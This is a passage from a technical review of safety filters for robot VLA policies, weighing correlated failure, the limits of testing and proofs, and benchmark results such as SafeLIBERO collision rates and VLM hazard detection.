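The policy and the filter may also share a pretrained network. *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models* (2025) found that filters built on DINOv2, a general-purpose image network, performed consistently well across its tasks. Robot policies use such networks too, because robot data is scarce and expensive. If a designer picks the same network for both, any object it represents poorly becomes hard for both the policy and the filter.

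The link is closest in the design of Park and colleagues, where the policy's own attention decides which object the filter leaves off its list of obstacles. They measured this signal in 80 episodes, 44 of them successful, while a different filter was in control. Early in an episode, attention on the correct object separated successes from failures with an AUC of 0.89, meaning that a randomly chosen success scored higher than a randomly chosen failure 89% of the time. Park and colleagues see this as good news because a better policy should produce a better filter, but it also means that the signal is weakest in the episodes that go wrong. Treating every object as an obstacle when the attention is ambiguous reduces the problem, but doesn't help when the attention strongly favors the wrong object. If the policy reaches for a vase instead of a bowl, the filter exempts the vase. Park and colleagues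 counted failed tasks, not collisions, so their experiment indicates that m exceeds the average error rate but does not measure m.

Buying the hazard model from a different company may help less than expected. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared how 71 language models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. For a text model and a related vision-language model from the same developer, the figure was 97%. Pairs of more accurate models agreed more in their errors, even when they came from different companies. These figures measure how similar the errors are when both models err, while m depends on how often the second model errs when the first does. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) comes closer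 to measuring that. It compared forecasts by three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 yes-or-no questions and found correlations between 0.74 and 0.82 in the errors of each pair. Neither study tested hazards in camera images, but both make it unsafe to assume that two large models fail independently.

A different kind of sensor is a better remedy. Nuclear plants commonly have protection channels that measure different physical quantities, such as temperature and pressure. The Lidar filter of Dawson and colleagues does something similar for robots, because Lidar still works in poor light. But a second sensor cannot supply a missing rule, such as the one against holding water above a laptop.

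### Harm from the filter itself

Not every intervention that spoils a task counts towards w, because a failure such as not delivering a cup usually harms nobody. *VLPSA* (2026) describes a filter that protects the whole body of a VLA-controlled robot. The filter improved collision avoidance in all cases. It hindered some tasks but raised the success rate on others by preventing collisions that would have ended the episode.

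Some interventions create danger. When no command satisfies all the constraints, the filter of Park and colleagues stops the arm, which is harmless on an empty table but may not be in the path of a moving cart. Tabbara and colleagues found that their latent safety filter sometimes pushed the gripper into a pose from which it could no longer grasp a block properly. In a smaller share of failures, it drove the arm out of the camera's view, which made the filter less effective. An intervention against one hazard can therefore raise m for the next.

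The worst false alarms come in situations that the designers did not expect. Littlewood and Rushby describe one on American Airlines Flight 903 in May 1997, when the aircraft was rolling violently in a succession of stalls. A monitor checked whether the data on one of the electronic buses was plausible, and its designers had classed any roll rate above 40 degrees per second as implausible. The aircraft really was rolling faster than that, so the monitor, working as specified, treated the bus as faulty and triggered a reset, which blanked the pilots' main instruments while they were trying to recover.

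Designers can lower w by making the filter intervene less, but this may raise m. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because the tanks feeding them had run dry, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. A separate unit monitored the fuel level and could raise a warning, but the aircraft used that warning only if both main fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that the designers wanted to avoid false alarms. The rule made the backup depend on the computers it was supposed to back up. The attention signal in Park and colleagues' filter involves the same trade-off, since it prevents needless blocking but makes the filter depend on the policy. Wider safety margins have the opposite effect, catching more misplaced hazards but causing more detours and stops.

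The formula u·m + w also treats all harms as equal. Littlewood and Rushby multiply each term by a cost, which can change the conclusion about whether a filter helps. In the third example, the filter doubled the risk. But if each harm the policy causes is ten times as bad as each harm the filter causes, the expected cost is 0.01 without the filter and 10 × 0.00002 + 0.002 = 0.0022 with it, a reduction of more than three quarters.

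### A channel that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby looked for a kind of second channel for which the covariance term disappears. They started from Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two systems that can each shut down the reactor. The main system has about 100,000 lines of code. Nobody could plausibly claim that it was free of faults, so the requirement was that it fail at most once in 1,000 demands. The second system is hard-wired and does far less, and it is so simple that engineers might argue it has no design faults.

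They call such a channel "possibly perfect". A perfect channel never fails, however long it operates, and assessors express their doubt as a probability that the channel is imperfect. Let p_A be the probability that the complex channel fails on a randomly chosen demand, and p_B the probability that the simple channel is imperfect. Then

P(system fails on a random demand) ≤ p_A × p_B

The system can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect, so the probability of system failure is at most the probability that both are true. The proof assumes the worst about an imperfect B, that it fails whenever A does. The two events are independent once p_A and p_B are given, because B's design determines whether it is perfect, regardless of how difficult a demand is for A. Their probabilities can therefore be multiplied. If both channels merely fail rarely, a difficult demand raises the chance that both fail,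 and the product of their failure probabilities is no longer a bound.

Assessors do not know p_A and p_B exactly, and one mistake, such as a misunderstood requirement, could make both channels fail. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a probability C for common causes, which gives a total of approximately C + P_A × P_B, where P_A and P_B are the assessors' estimates. In their example, C = 10⁻⁵, P_A = 10⁻³ and P_B = 10⁻², so the total is about 2 × 10⁻⁵. Making each channel ten times better would reduce the total only to about 1.01 × 10⁻⁵, because C would not change. For systems in which a monitor watches a continuously operating program, they add a similar term for shared mechanisms such as sensors.

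In a robot with a learned safe set, the code that solves the quadratic program is a natural candidate for the possibly perfect part, because it is short and engineers can prove that it meets an exact specification. The set supplied to it cannot qualify, because a single failure in testing rules out perfection, and Brunke and colleagues found that GPT-4o missed 1% of the correct constraints. A much better model would still face a problem that Littlewood and Rushby describe. They write that how well a monitored property matches the event it stands for "is not a global attribute, but varies from one demand to another". Engineers must therefore measure it as a failure rate, which can be correlated with the policy's. On Flight 903, the monitor worked but the property it checked was flawed. *Modeling the probability of failure on demand*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, later extended the approach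 to a channel that is only "quasi-perfect", but a model with a known miss rate of 1% does not fit that description either.

This lets us estimate what the proof contributes. Let e be the probability that the enforcement code is imperfect, and assume again that imperfect code fails whenever it matters. The risk is then at most u(m + e) + w. Suppose e is 0.01 for code that engineers have tested but not proved, and a proof reduces it to zero. With u = 0.05 and w = 0, the bounds are as follows.

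| m | Risk with unproved code | Risk with proved code | Share of the risk that the proof removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0255 | 0.0250 | 2% |
| 0.02 | 0.0015 | 0.0010 | 33% |
| 0.0001 | 0.000505 | 0.000005 | 99% |

The proof helps most when the learned model is almost always right. If the model misses half of the dangerous cases, the proof makes hardly any difference, and improving the model or adding a second sensor would help far more. Zero is also too optimistic a value for e. Littlewood and Rushby consider values between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻² credible for a channel with strong evidence of perfection, because the specification, the analysis and the verification tools may all contain mistakes.

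### What testing can establish

The proof doesn't help estimate m, so the estimate has to come from tests. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. After n trials without a failure, we can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this rule to surgeons who report no complications in a series of more than 30 operations. Three hundred trouble-free trips with the cup would put the rate of harm below 1% with the same confidence, provided the trips are independent. Three hundred trips past the same laptop in the same kitchen are closer to a single trial of whether the robot recognises laptops.

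Only the encounters in which the policy is about to do harm provide evidence about m. To show that m is below 2%, the filter must catch the hazard in 150 such cases without a miss. That takes about 3,000 ordinary encounters at u = 0.05, and 150,000 with a better policy at u = 0.001. The theorem about the filter does not shorten the test. If the robot completes 3,000 ordinary encounters without harm, the 3/n rule already puts its total risk, including w, below 0.001, with or without the theorem. Engineers can save time by staging dangerous scenes, but the result then depends on how well they guess which scenes will be dangerous. The tests will omit any hazard they did not think of, and the model's training data may omit it for the same reason.

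The numbers become hopeless for the most demanding applications. Butler and Finelli considered a flight computer that may fail with a probability of only 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour flight. With one copy on test, the expected time until the first failure is more than a million years. With 10,000 copies it is 114 years. In the same year Littlewood and Strigini, in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993), reached a similar result by a Bayesian route. If an observer starts with no opinion about a program's reliability and sees it run for t₀ hours without failure, the probability that it will run for a further t hours is

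t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 failure-free hours is one half. Making the same claim for a billion hours would take about a billion hours of testing, unless the observer had strong grounds for confidence beforehand. A proof could supply such grounds, but Littlewood and Strigini point out that it applies to a formal description of the product and its environment. That description can closely match the enforcement code, but its accuracy is doubtful for a kitchen seen through a VLM.

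Most robots do not need failure rates as low as aviation's. To show a risk below one in a million per encounter, engineers would need 3 million encounters without harm. At one encounter a minute, that would take a single robot nearly six years and a hundred robots about three weeks. Engineers have to repeat the test whenever they replace the model with a better one, because the new model has no record. Littlewood and Strigini made the same point about repaired software. A bad fix can reduce reliability by any amount, and only a long run without failures restores confidence.

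Measuring the failure rates of the policy and the filter's perception separately and multiplying them would take much less testing, but it is the mistake Butler and Finelli warned against most strongly. They describe three versions of a program that each fail once in 10,000 hours and fail together once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would most likely show no joint failure. An engineer who took this as evidence of independence would calculate a system failure rate of 3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, but the true rate would be at least 10⁻⁵.

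Computers have become much faster since 1993, and robots can now go through millions of simulated encounters. Looking back in 2011, Littlewood and Strigini accepted that faster simulation had moved the limits on what testing can show, but denied ever having set a fixed numerical ceiling. The doubt then becomes whether the simulated world resembles the real one and whether the software judges each outcome correctly. A simulator can do this well for collisions. For spills over electronics, somebody must have specified that they matter, which is the same knowledge the filter may lack. Littlewood and Strigini also complained that nobody was collecting data on how often "proved" properties turned out to be false. Without such data, the value of e is also a matter of judgement.

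### Which position the arithmetic supports

A filter lowers total risk when the unfiltered policy's risk, u, is high and the harm the filter itself causes, w, is small. Unfiltered VLA policies collide in most episodes of benchmarks designed to provoke collisions, so even a filter that misses half of the hazards prevents a lot of harm there. This benefit doesn't require a theorem about the supplied set. The case for a filter weakens as policies improve, because u falls while w may not. It also weakens as the filter shares more cameras, networks and training data with the policy.

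The sceptics are right that the filter adds no assurance unless somebody has measured m under the conditions of use. Without that measurement, the only justified value is m = 1, which makes the filtered robot's justified risk u + w, higher than the risk of the policy alone. With it, the justified risk is u times the upper bound on m, plus the upper bound on w. The proof affects this sum only through e, which becomes the decisive term only when tests have already shown m to be very small.

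The label "provably safe" can also lead operators to run the robot near people more often. When w is zero, the filter multiplies the risk per encounter by m. If m is 0.02, an operator could run the robot near people fifty times as often before the total harm returned to its old level, but if m is 0.5, running it twice as often would be enough.

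## Experiments with and without a filter

A theorem gives no values for u, m and w, which determine whether a filter lowers the total risk. Researchers can at least run the same robot with and without its filter and count the collisions. Most such experiments on VLA models use SafeLIBERO, a benchmark that Hu and colleagues built to test AEGIS, because the arm rarely hits anything in the standard LIBERO tasks.

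### AEGIS on SafeLIBERO

SafeLIBERO is a set of simulated household tasks for one robot arm, such as putting a bowl on top of a cabinet. Hu and colleagues took 16 tasks from four suites called Spatial, Object, Goal and Long, whose tasks chain several steps together. They built two scenarios for each task. In Level I, an everyday object stands close to the item the robot must pick up, and in Level II, it stands in the arm's path. They ran each scenario 50 times with the objects in random positions, for 1,600 episodes in total. A collision does not end an episode, so the robot can knock over a carton of milk and still complete its task.

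The policy was a version of π0.5, a leading VLA model, trained on LIBERO. AEGIS raised the share of collision-free episodes from 18.7% to 77.9% when the robot could move its hand but not turn it, and from 17.1% to 68.9% when it could do both. The share of episodes with a collision therefore fell by nearly three quarters in the first setting and about five eighths in the second.

The filter also raised the task success rate, from 50.9% to 68.1% without turning and from 57.8% to 67.5% with turning, because the unfiltered arm often knocked over an obstacle that then hid the target. In the Long suite with all motions, however, success fell from 54.3% to 46.3%. Hu and colleagues observed that the filter could push the hand higher than it usually went in the policy's training data, and that the policy might then behave erratically and fail to recover.

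The paper attributes the remaining collisions mainly to perception errors, such as misnaming an obstacle, and partly to the arm's unprotected links. It does not report how many collisions each caused. The division matters for the dispute because perception errors violate the perception assumption, while the links could hit something even with a perfect map of hazards.

The VLM's task was also easier than it would be in a kitchen, because its prompt encouraged it to choose from a predefined list of names and every scene contained an obstacle. The trial therefore provides little evidence about hazards not on the list.

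### Collisions with the right obstacle in the filter

Other groups have since tested filters that could not misname the obstacle. *VLPSA* reports a second run of AEGIS on SafeLIBERO in which correct labels from the simulator replaced the VLM's answers. The robot avoided collisions in 73.0% of episodes, against 23.1% without a filter. The filter cut the collision rate by 65%, compared with 62% in the original run, so correct labels seem to have helped very little. The second run also used a faster control loop and counted collisions differently, but comparing each run with its own unfiltered baseline removes some of that difference.

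Park and colleagues compared their own filter, KNOWS, with a simpler one that receives the obstacle's true outline from the simulator once, at the start of the episode, and builds one ellipsoid that never changes. The simpler filter therefore has ground truth only for the start of the episode. They ran 200 episodes for each suite and level, again with π0.5 as the policy.

In the static scenes the start-only filter still let the robot collide in 4% to 36% of episodes, depending on the suite and level. The average was 20.8%, compared with 82.3% for the unfiltered policy. The filter had the right obstacle and the obstacle did not move, so the only perception error left was a small one in the shape of the ellipsoid. Most of these collisions must have other causes:

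- The filter protects only the hand, so the elbow or upper arm can hit something.
- A separate controller turns each command for the hand into joint motions, and it does not follow the command exactly.
- The barrier function is a relaxed version of the condition that proves two ellipsoids separate. Park and colleagues call it "a practical safety margin rather than a formal collision-free certificate".
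- They count contact with any non-target obstacle, while the start-only filter knows about one.

The gap between 31.1% for AEGIS and 20.8% here suggests that perception may account for about a third of the remaining collisions. This is only a rough guide, because the trials used different barrier functions and counting methods.

### Obstacles that move

Park and colleagues also added a third level to SafeLIBERO, in which the obstacle slides to a new position during the episode. The obstacle takes 1.5 seconds to get there and moves more slowly than the arm, so a competent filter has time to react.

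In the Goal suite, the robot collided in 90.0% of these episodes without a filter, 90.5% with the start-only filter and 30.5% with KNOWS. The averages over all four suites were 76.3%, 70.8% and 26.9%. The start-only filter had correct information when the episode began, but it kept protecting the place where the obstacle had been, which did not reduce collisions in the Goal suite. Even a perfect detector and a correct proof would not have prevented these collisions, because the theorem assumes that obstacles stay still.

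KNOWS does better because it updates every object's position at each step, but it does worse when nothing moves. Its collision rate in the static scenes averaged 27.4%, and it was higher than the start-only filter's in seven of the eight combinations of suite and level. The gap was widest in Level II of the Long suite, where the rates were 39.5% for KNOWS and 14.0% for the start-only filter. KNOWS must infer from the policy's attention which object to leave unprotected, and this inference may fail more often in long tasks because they often involve several objects in turn. Perception errors matter too, since the tracker can confuse objects when the arm blocks the view.

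Two features of the trial favour KNOWS. Park and colleagues examined four episodes from one of the test suites to choose which part of the network supplies the attention signal. They also fine-tuned the segmentation model to recognise the movable objects in the scenes, so the filter did not have to handle unfamiliar objects. The filter's computations take 49 of the 50 milliseconds available in each control step, on a workstation with two high-end graphics cards.

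A filter that reduced collisions sometimes also reduced task success. With moving obstacles in the Spatial suite, success fell from 86.5% without a filter to 66.5% with KNOWS. But most of the unfiltered successes involved a collision, and the share of episodes with a collision-free success rose from 14.5% to 54.5%.

### The arm and the object it carries

*VLPSA* tests a filter whose protected shape covers the whole robot. Depth sensors map the occupied space, so the filter does not need a model to identify the hazards. The software computes a barrier function that is zero on every occupied surface and positive in free space, then imposes the barrier condition at hundreds of points spread over the arm. When the hand closes on an object, the software adds points for the object too, treating it as part of the last link.

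The robot avoided collisions in 91.2% of the 1,600 SafeLIBERO episodes, compared with 73.0% for AEGIS under the same rules. Without the extra points for the carried object, the figure was 76.7%. Covering the rest of the arm therefore gained 3.7 percentage points over AEGIS, and covering the carried object gained another 14.5. Many of the filtered robot's collisions in these scenes involved the object it was carrying. The AEGIS ellipsoid around the hand does not grow when the hand picks up a carton. Its theorem covers only the hand, so a carried carton can strike a bottle without contradicting the theorem.

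The full-body filter's wider protection reduced task completion to 55.5%, compared with 68.1% with AEGIS, though this was still above the 49.1% without a filter. In the Object suite, the robot completed 39.0% of tasks with the full-body filter and 49.5% without a filter. Some of these failures occurred because the policy tried to pick up an object that the filter would not let it touch. The two filters had similar rates of tasks completed without a collision, 52.1% for the full-body filter and 54.4% for AEGIS. Which filter is better depends on how much worse a collision is than an unfinished task.

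Even the full-body filter allowed collisions in 8.8% of episodes. The researchers, at the California Institute of Technology, give three reasons. The sensors never detect some obstacles. A carried object can slip in the grip, so that the added points no longer cover it. The third is a fault of the simulator, whose physics engine computes contact with simplified shapes that can stick out beyond the visible object. The filter does not account for these invisible edges, and touching one can push the arm off course into a real collision.

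This fault also affects the collision counts. The researchers discarded contacts in which the visible shapes did not overlap and the obstacle did not move. By this test, 89% of the collisions recorded for the unfiltered policy were real, but only 41% of those recorded with the full-body filter. The automatic check in THU-RCSCT's *SafeLIBERO*, the public release of the original benchmark, instead identifies the one obstacle in the workspace and counts a displacement of 1 millimetre as a collision. The clear differences between filters were the same under both rules, but absolute collision rates from different groups cannot be compared directly.

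The confidence intervals are narrow, about 1.4 percentage points either way for the 91.2%, but they are calculated as if the 1,600 episodes were independent. The benchmark contains 50 variations on each of 32 scenarios, so the intervals show how the result would vary with new positions of the same objects. A new set of tasks could change it by much more.

### Correcting the plan instead of the command

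AEGIS corrects one command at a time, so it may intervene only when the hand is already close to the obstacle. English, Zheng and Ewetz (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching*, correct the policy's plan while the policy is still producing it. π0.5 starts from random noise and refines it in ten steps into a plan of ten actions. After each refinement, the method predicts where the hand would be after every action and checks the condition

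B_j ≥ (1 − γ)·B_{j−1}

where B_j is the gap between the hand and the obstacle after action j, less a margin of 1 cm. This is the barrier condition for a robot that moves in discrete steps. With γ = 0.9, a gap of 21 cm (B = 20 cm) may shrink to 3 cm (B = 2 cm) in one step, but no further. If any step of the plan breaks the condition, an optimiser finds the smallest change that repairs the plan, and the policy continues refining from the corrected version. The policy can therefore adapt the rest of its plan to the correction.

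English and colleagues report that the robot avoided collisions in 82.8% of episodes and completed 81.6% of its tasks, compared with 77.9% and 68.1% for AEGIS. Task success rose most in the Long suite, from 43.8% to 76.8%. Correcting the plan early may well disrupt the policy less than correcting it late, but this comparison cannot show how much of the gain comes from that.

English and colleagues took obstacle positions from the simulator, which they say isolates control from perception. But their figures for AEGIS match those Hu and colleagues published, and in that work AEGIS had to find the obstacles with a VLM and cameras. The 5-point advantage in collision avoidance therefore combines the effects of better control and perfect information. The time limits also seem to differ. Hu and colleagues ended Object suite episodes after 300 steps, but English and colleagues report an average of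 484 steps on one Object task, so their robot must have had longer to finish.

Even with perfect information, collisions occurred in the other 17.2% of episodes. The method treats the obstacle as a sphere and protects only the hand. On one Object task, it avoided collisions in 46% of episodes, compared with 78% for AEGIS. English and colleagues suspect that the simplified shape underestimated the clearance needed.

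The table gives the results for scenes with a stationary obstacle. The figures for KNOWS and the start-only filter are averages over the four suites and two levels.

| Filter | How the filter learned about obstacles | Collision rate without it | Collision rate with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS, all motions | A VLM named one, cameras located it | 82.9% | 31.1% |
| KNOWS | A trained model tracked every object | 82.3% | 27.4% |
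| AEGIS, second run | The simulator named one | 76.9% | 27.0% |
| Start-only filter | The simulator outlined one at the start | 82.3% | 20.8% |
| Constrained flow matching | The simulator gave the position | 81.3% | 17.2% |
| Full-body filter | Depth sensors mapped the occupied space | 76.9% | 8.8% |

The first five filters protect only the hand. Even with exact positions, the best of them has a collision rate of 17%, and only the filter that covers the arm and its load gets below 10%. On this benchmark, an incomplete model of the robot seems to cause about as many of the remaining collisions as mistakes about the obstacle. Sceptics who expect all the uncertainty to come from the perception model would not have predicted this. But SafeLIBERO makes recognition easy, so perception errors could cause most of the collisions in a less orderly setting.

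The table also shows no evidence that a formal certificate reduced collisions. AEGIS has a theorem and KNOWS does not treat its barrier as a certificate, yet collision rates with the two filters were similar. Both prevented most collisions by slowing the hand near an object whose estimated position was roughly correct.

### Filters that are themselves learned

Tabbara and colleagues tested a latent safety filter with two kinds of input. One version received the true simulator state, including every object's position. The other received camera images and a written constraint such as "avoid the wine bottle". Both versions used the same tasks, scenes and training objective, so the comparison is close to a controlled experiment on perception. The nominal policy was a simple scripted controller that ignored the constraint. In the first task, the robot had to carry a block to a goal without touching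 the named objects. In the second, it had to wipe dirt off a table. Each result comes from 50 scenes.

| Condition | Carrying: collision rate | Carrying: success | Wiping: collision rate | Wiping: dirt removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 76% | 100% | 84% | 62% |
| Filter with true state | 46% | 60% | 48% | 9% |
| Filter with camera images | 46% | 40% | 72% | 6% |

Even with perfect information, the robot collided in almost half of the scenes. Since the filter knew where everything was, the fault lies in its learned judgement of which states and actions are safe, which an AEGIS-type filter computes with geometry. Replacing the true state with images raised the collision rate from 48% to 72% in the wiping task. In the carrying task, it left the collision rate unchanged but lowered the success rate by 20 percentage points. With 50 scenes, each figure near 50% is uncertain by about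 14 points either way.

Tabbara and colleagues also trained separate filters for single objects. In the wiping task, these filters had a collision rate of 18% when given the true state and 58% when given images. Most of the remaining collisions came from perception errors. The main camera's images did not always show whether the arm was touching an object or merely in front of it. When two forbidden objects stood close together, the filter sometimes steered the arm away from one and into the other.

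Task success fell much more than in the AEGIS trials. The filtered robot removed less than a tenth of the dirt, often because it jittered in front of an obstacle and made no progress. This is partly due to the scripted controller, which follows a fixed plan and keeps steering the robot the same way. Even so, people are unlikely to keep using a filter that leaves a robot nearly useless.

The language-conditioned filter distinguished the named object from others. In a separate test, the controller headed straight for one of two objects. The robot touched the forbidden object in 26% of runs and the permitted one in 74%. With objects the filter had not seen in training, collisions with the forbidden object rose to 52% of runs. Training used exact distances from the simulator as labels because Tabbara and colleagues found the VLMs they tested too unreliable to supply them.

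The filter is also too slow for real-time control. Choosing among up to 200 candidate actions takes about 220 milliseconds, but a control step allows only 50. The simulation paused while the filter ran, whereas people and rolling objects near a real arm would keep moving, so these collision rates would not carry over without a faster version. The simplest faster version, which executes the backup policy directly, takes 43 milliseconds and had similar collision rates on most tasks.

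Checking a learned filter's output can make it more reliable. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) trained a simulated car to reach a goal or follow a circle without hitting walls or pillars, using two filters built around the same kind of learned backup policy. One filter relied on a network's estimate of whether the current state was safe. The other simulated the proposed action, followed by the backup policy, and allowed the action only if the car could then reach a safe state, such as standing still. The first filter reduced violations but did not eliminate them. The second had none in either task over five training runs, each with at least 100,000 steps.

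Here the filter's validity eliminated the few remaining violations, as supporters of formal guarantees would expect. The conditions were ideal because the walls and pillars were fixed and fully specified, and the filter made its predictions with the same simulator that served as the world. Oh and colleagues removed the assumptions about perception and the equations of motion, and the remaining guarantee held.

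### Zero violations on a real arm

Brunke and colleagues report the cleanest result, which they obtained on a real robot arm. A person steered the arm remotely through three scenes while its hand was empty or held a dry sponge, a cup of water, a lit candle or a knife. The researchers ran five trajectories for each of eight combinations of scene and object, or 40 per method, and measured the share of time steps in which the arm broke any constraint.

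With the cup of water near the books, the unfiltered arm broke a constraint 70% of the time. With a filter that covered only physical collisions, it still did so 65% of the time, because holding water above a book involves no collision. With the semantic filter, the arm broke no constraints in this or any other combination tested.

The score covers limits on the joints and on collisions, which engineers can specify and check, and the spatial rules that the language model wrote for each scene. Brunke and colleagues say that their filter can account for "any semantic constraints generated by our synthesis module". If the language model had failed to list a laptop, the arm could have carried water over it for the whole trajectory and still scored 0%. The 40 trajectories therefore test whether the arm stays inside the supplied safe set, which the theorem already guarantees. That is worth testing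 on hardware, since delays or poor tracking could have taken the arm outside the set, but it provides no evidence that the set was right.

The evidence about the set comes from the separate test of GPT-4o, which involved no robot. When Brunke and colleagues asked about each pair of object and relation separately, the model found 99% of the constraints, and 60% of its answers were correct. When they asked for all the constraints at once, it found only 78%, and 29% of its answers were correct. Asking about each pair separately thus cut the share of missed constraints from 22% to 1%. Even if GPT-4o had missed nothing in a fresh set of 50 constraints, the 3/n rule would only put its miss rate below 6%.

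If only 60% of the generated rules are necessary, some of the violations without the filter were probably harmless movements through space that the language model had forbidden for no good reason. The difference between 70% and 0% then overstates the danger that the filter removed. In the robot trials, the researchers repeated each query about a spatial relation several times and took the majority answer, which should remove the model's random mistakes but not its consistent ones.

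In one smaller test, people steering the arm to transport a bottle completed 132 transports an hour with the filter and 120 without it, while the time spent violating constraints fell from 5% to zero. A second test examined the restriction on tilting, which the filter treats as a penalty. With the restriction active, the hand's median turning speed was 75% lower, but the arm could still tilt the cup.

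### Beyond the test scenes

Simulated trials are good for finding which assumption failed, because researchers can give a filter the true positions, freeze its map or remove the protection of the carried object, and measure the effect of each change on the same tasks. These effects would be harder to isolate in a working kitchen. The trials are also easy to repeat when a new model replaces the old one. Under the time limits that Hu and colleagues set, all of SafeLIBERO amounts to at most about eight hours of robot operation.

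Eight hours is very little exposure, and the conditions are unusual. SafeLIBERO puts an obstacle in or near the robot's way in every episode, which is why the unfiltered collision rate is around 80%. This is a sensible way to collect many dangerous moments quickly, but the resulting u doesn't measure how often the same policy would hit something in an ordinary home. Harm from the filter is even harder to measure on SafeLIBERO, because it has no episodes in which the filter should do nothing. A filter could pass the benchmark and still be a nuisance or a danger in the many situations where the policy was doing fine.

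Under the benchmark's original rule, moving a milk carton by 1 millimetre counts as much as sweeping a wine bottle off the table, so a collision in these trials does not necessarily mean harm. The simulated depth readings have no noise, and the scenes contain no people.

Tests on real hardware avoid the simulator's faults, but most groups have used hardware for demonstrations. Hu and colleagues tried AEGIS on two real tasks, with two arrangements of obstacles each, and present the results as a video. The full-body filter ran on an arm that twice put a banana in a bowl while a person and a ball kept entering its workspace. Its barrier function stayed positive throughout, but, as with AEGIS, the software computed that function from its own estimate of the scene. In this case the estimate was a map from two laser scanners and two stereo cameras.

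Brunke and colleagues report no violations in 40 trajectories. If the trajectories were independent, the 3/n rule would put the share with a violation below about 7.5%. But they came in groups of five that shared a scene and an object, so the evidence is weaker than that. It also covers only the constraints that the filter already had.

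## Tests of the models that supply the safe set

Researchers can also test the learned part without moving a robot. They collect images or planned motions with known outcomes, use a model to predict which are dangerous, and count the mistakes. These tests are directly relevant to the perception assumption, which many of the robot trials satisfied by design.

### Eleven models and five hundred images

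Tabbara and colleagues tested whether a vision-language model could define the failure set for their latent safety filter. They ran the robot policy π0.5 in simulated tabletop scenes containing a milk carton, a wine bottle and a black book, and took 500 frames from the recordings. In 250 frames the robot, or something it held or pushed, was touching a forbidden object, or that object had already toppled. The other 250 showed no violation. The correct answers came from the simulator's logs. Each of eleven models received one frame at a time, seen from a fixed camera and a wrist camera, with a rule such as "avoid the wine bottle", and had to answer "failure" or "not failure".

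| Model | Failures caught | Harmless frames passed | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 | 56.4% | 95.2% | 75.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 52.8% | 91.2% | 72.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 55.2% | 77.6% | 66.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 33.2% | 94.8% | 64.0% |
| RoboBrain2.0-32B | 85.6% | 35.6% | 60.6% |
| Cosmos v3 Nano | 9.2% | 98.0% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 30.0% | 74.8% | 52.4% |
| RoboBrain2.5-8B | 1.6% | 100% | 50.8% |
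| Cosmos v2-8b | 1.2% | 100% | 50.6% |
| Cosmos v3 Super | 0% | 100% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0% | 100% | 50.0% |

The best model overall, Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, missed 109 of the 250 failures. Qwen3-VL-8B caught none and still had 50% accuracy, because half the frames were harmless. If only one frame in a thousand had shown a failure, the same answers would have been 99.9% accurate. RoboBrain2.0-32B caught the most failures but wrongly flagged 64% of the harmless frames, so a robot that stopped at every warning would hardly move.

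With 250 failure frames, the 56.4% figure is uncertain by about 6 points either way. The test cannot rank Gemini, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4-mini by the failures they catch, but it shows that all three miss a large share. The real uncertainty is somewhat wider because the frames come from only 14 task families with the same three obstacles.

Misses matter more than false alarms here, because a miss adds to the miss rate m, while a false alarm usually causes only a detour or a stop. In a latent safety filter, a miss also affects earlier states, because the filter values each state by the worst score ahead. If the model scores a toppled bottle as harmless, the states leading up to the toppling look harmless too, and the filter does not intervene.

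The models fail partly because of basic perception errors. Gemini correctly named the object in the gripper in 74.2% of frames and the object nearest to it in 73.0%, while GPT-5.5 did so in 46.0% and 52.2%. Showing Gemini motion in ten-frame clips did not help, and it detected only 37.6% of the clips that contained a violation.

The test was easier than the real job in one respect, because the prompt named the forbidden object and the model didn't have to know that a robot should not knock over a wine bottle. In Brunke and colleagues' test, GPT-4o had to supply the rules but had no images to interpret. A model that supplies a safe set in a kitchen has to interpret images and supply the rules. Tabbara and colleagues conclude that VLMs may be useful as rough annotators of training data but are not yet reliable enough to define a filter's failure set.

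### Newer models and motions not yet made

A filter has to recognise a collision before it happens. In *WAtcher*, Shan, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of prediction with 300 questions, 100 of them about real hazards. Each question gave the camera views, the robot's state and about one second of planned commands, and asked whether carrying out the commands would cause a hazard, such as a collision, a dropped object or a knife touching a hand. They scored the answers by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of hazards caught and the share of safe plans passed, so a model that always gives the same answer gets 50%.

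Of ten recent general-purpose models tested without any training on the task, GPT-6.1-Sol scored 73.0%, GPT-6-Astra 72.5%, Gemini 4 Argon 70.0% and Claude Opus 5.5 63.3%. These models are newer than the eleven above, but the scores don't show whether models have improved, because predicting a collision from a list of commands is a different task from spotting one in a picture. The models mostly missed collisions when the commands were joint angles for two arms. On the knife questions, their answers depended much more on whether there was a knife than on where the hand was. Richer inputs and one worked example per type of hazard raised the best score to 81.0%.

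Safe-Guard, a small specialised network, did much better. Shan and colleagues trained it on their own collection of 25,434 labelled examples, and it also receives a few frames of imagined video showing how the plan would turn out. It scored 94.2% on the same questions and 92.1% on a larger set of new examples, but 75.9% on four tasks absent from its training. A VLM with 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned on the same data, fell from 89.4% to 73.7%. Training on the right hazards therefore helps a great deal, but much of the gain disappears when the task changes.

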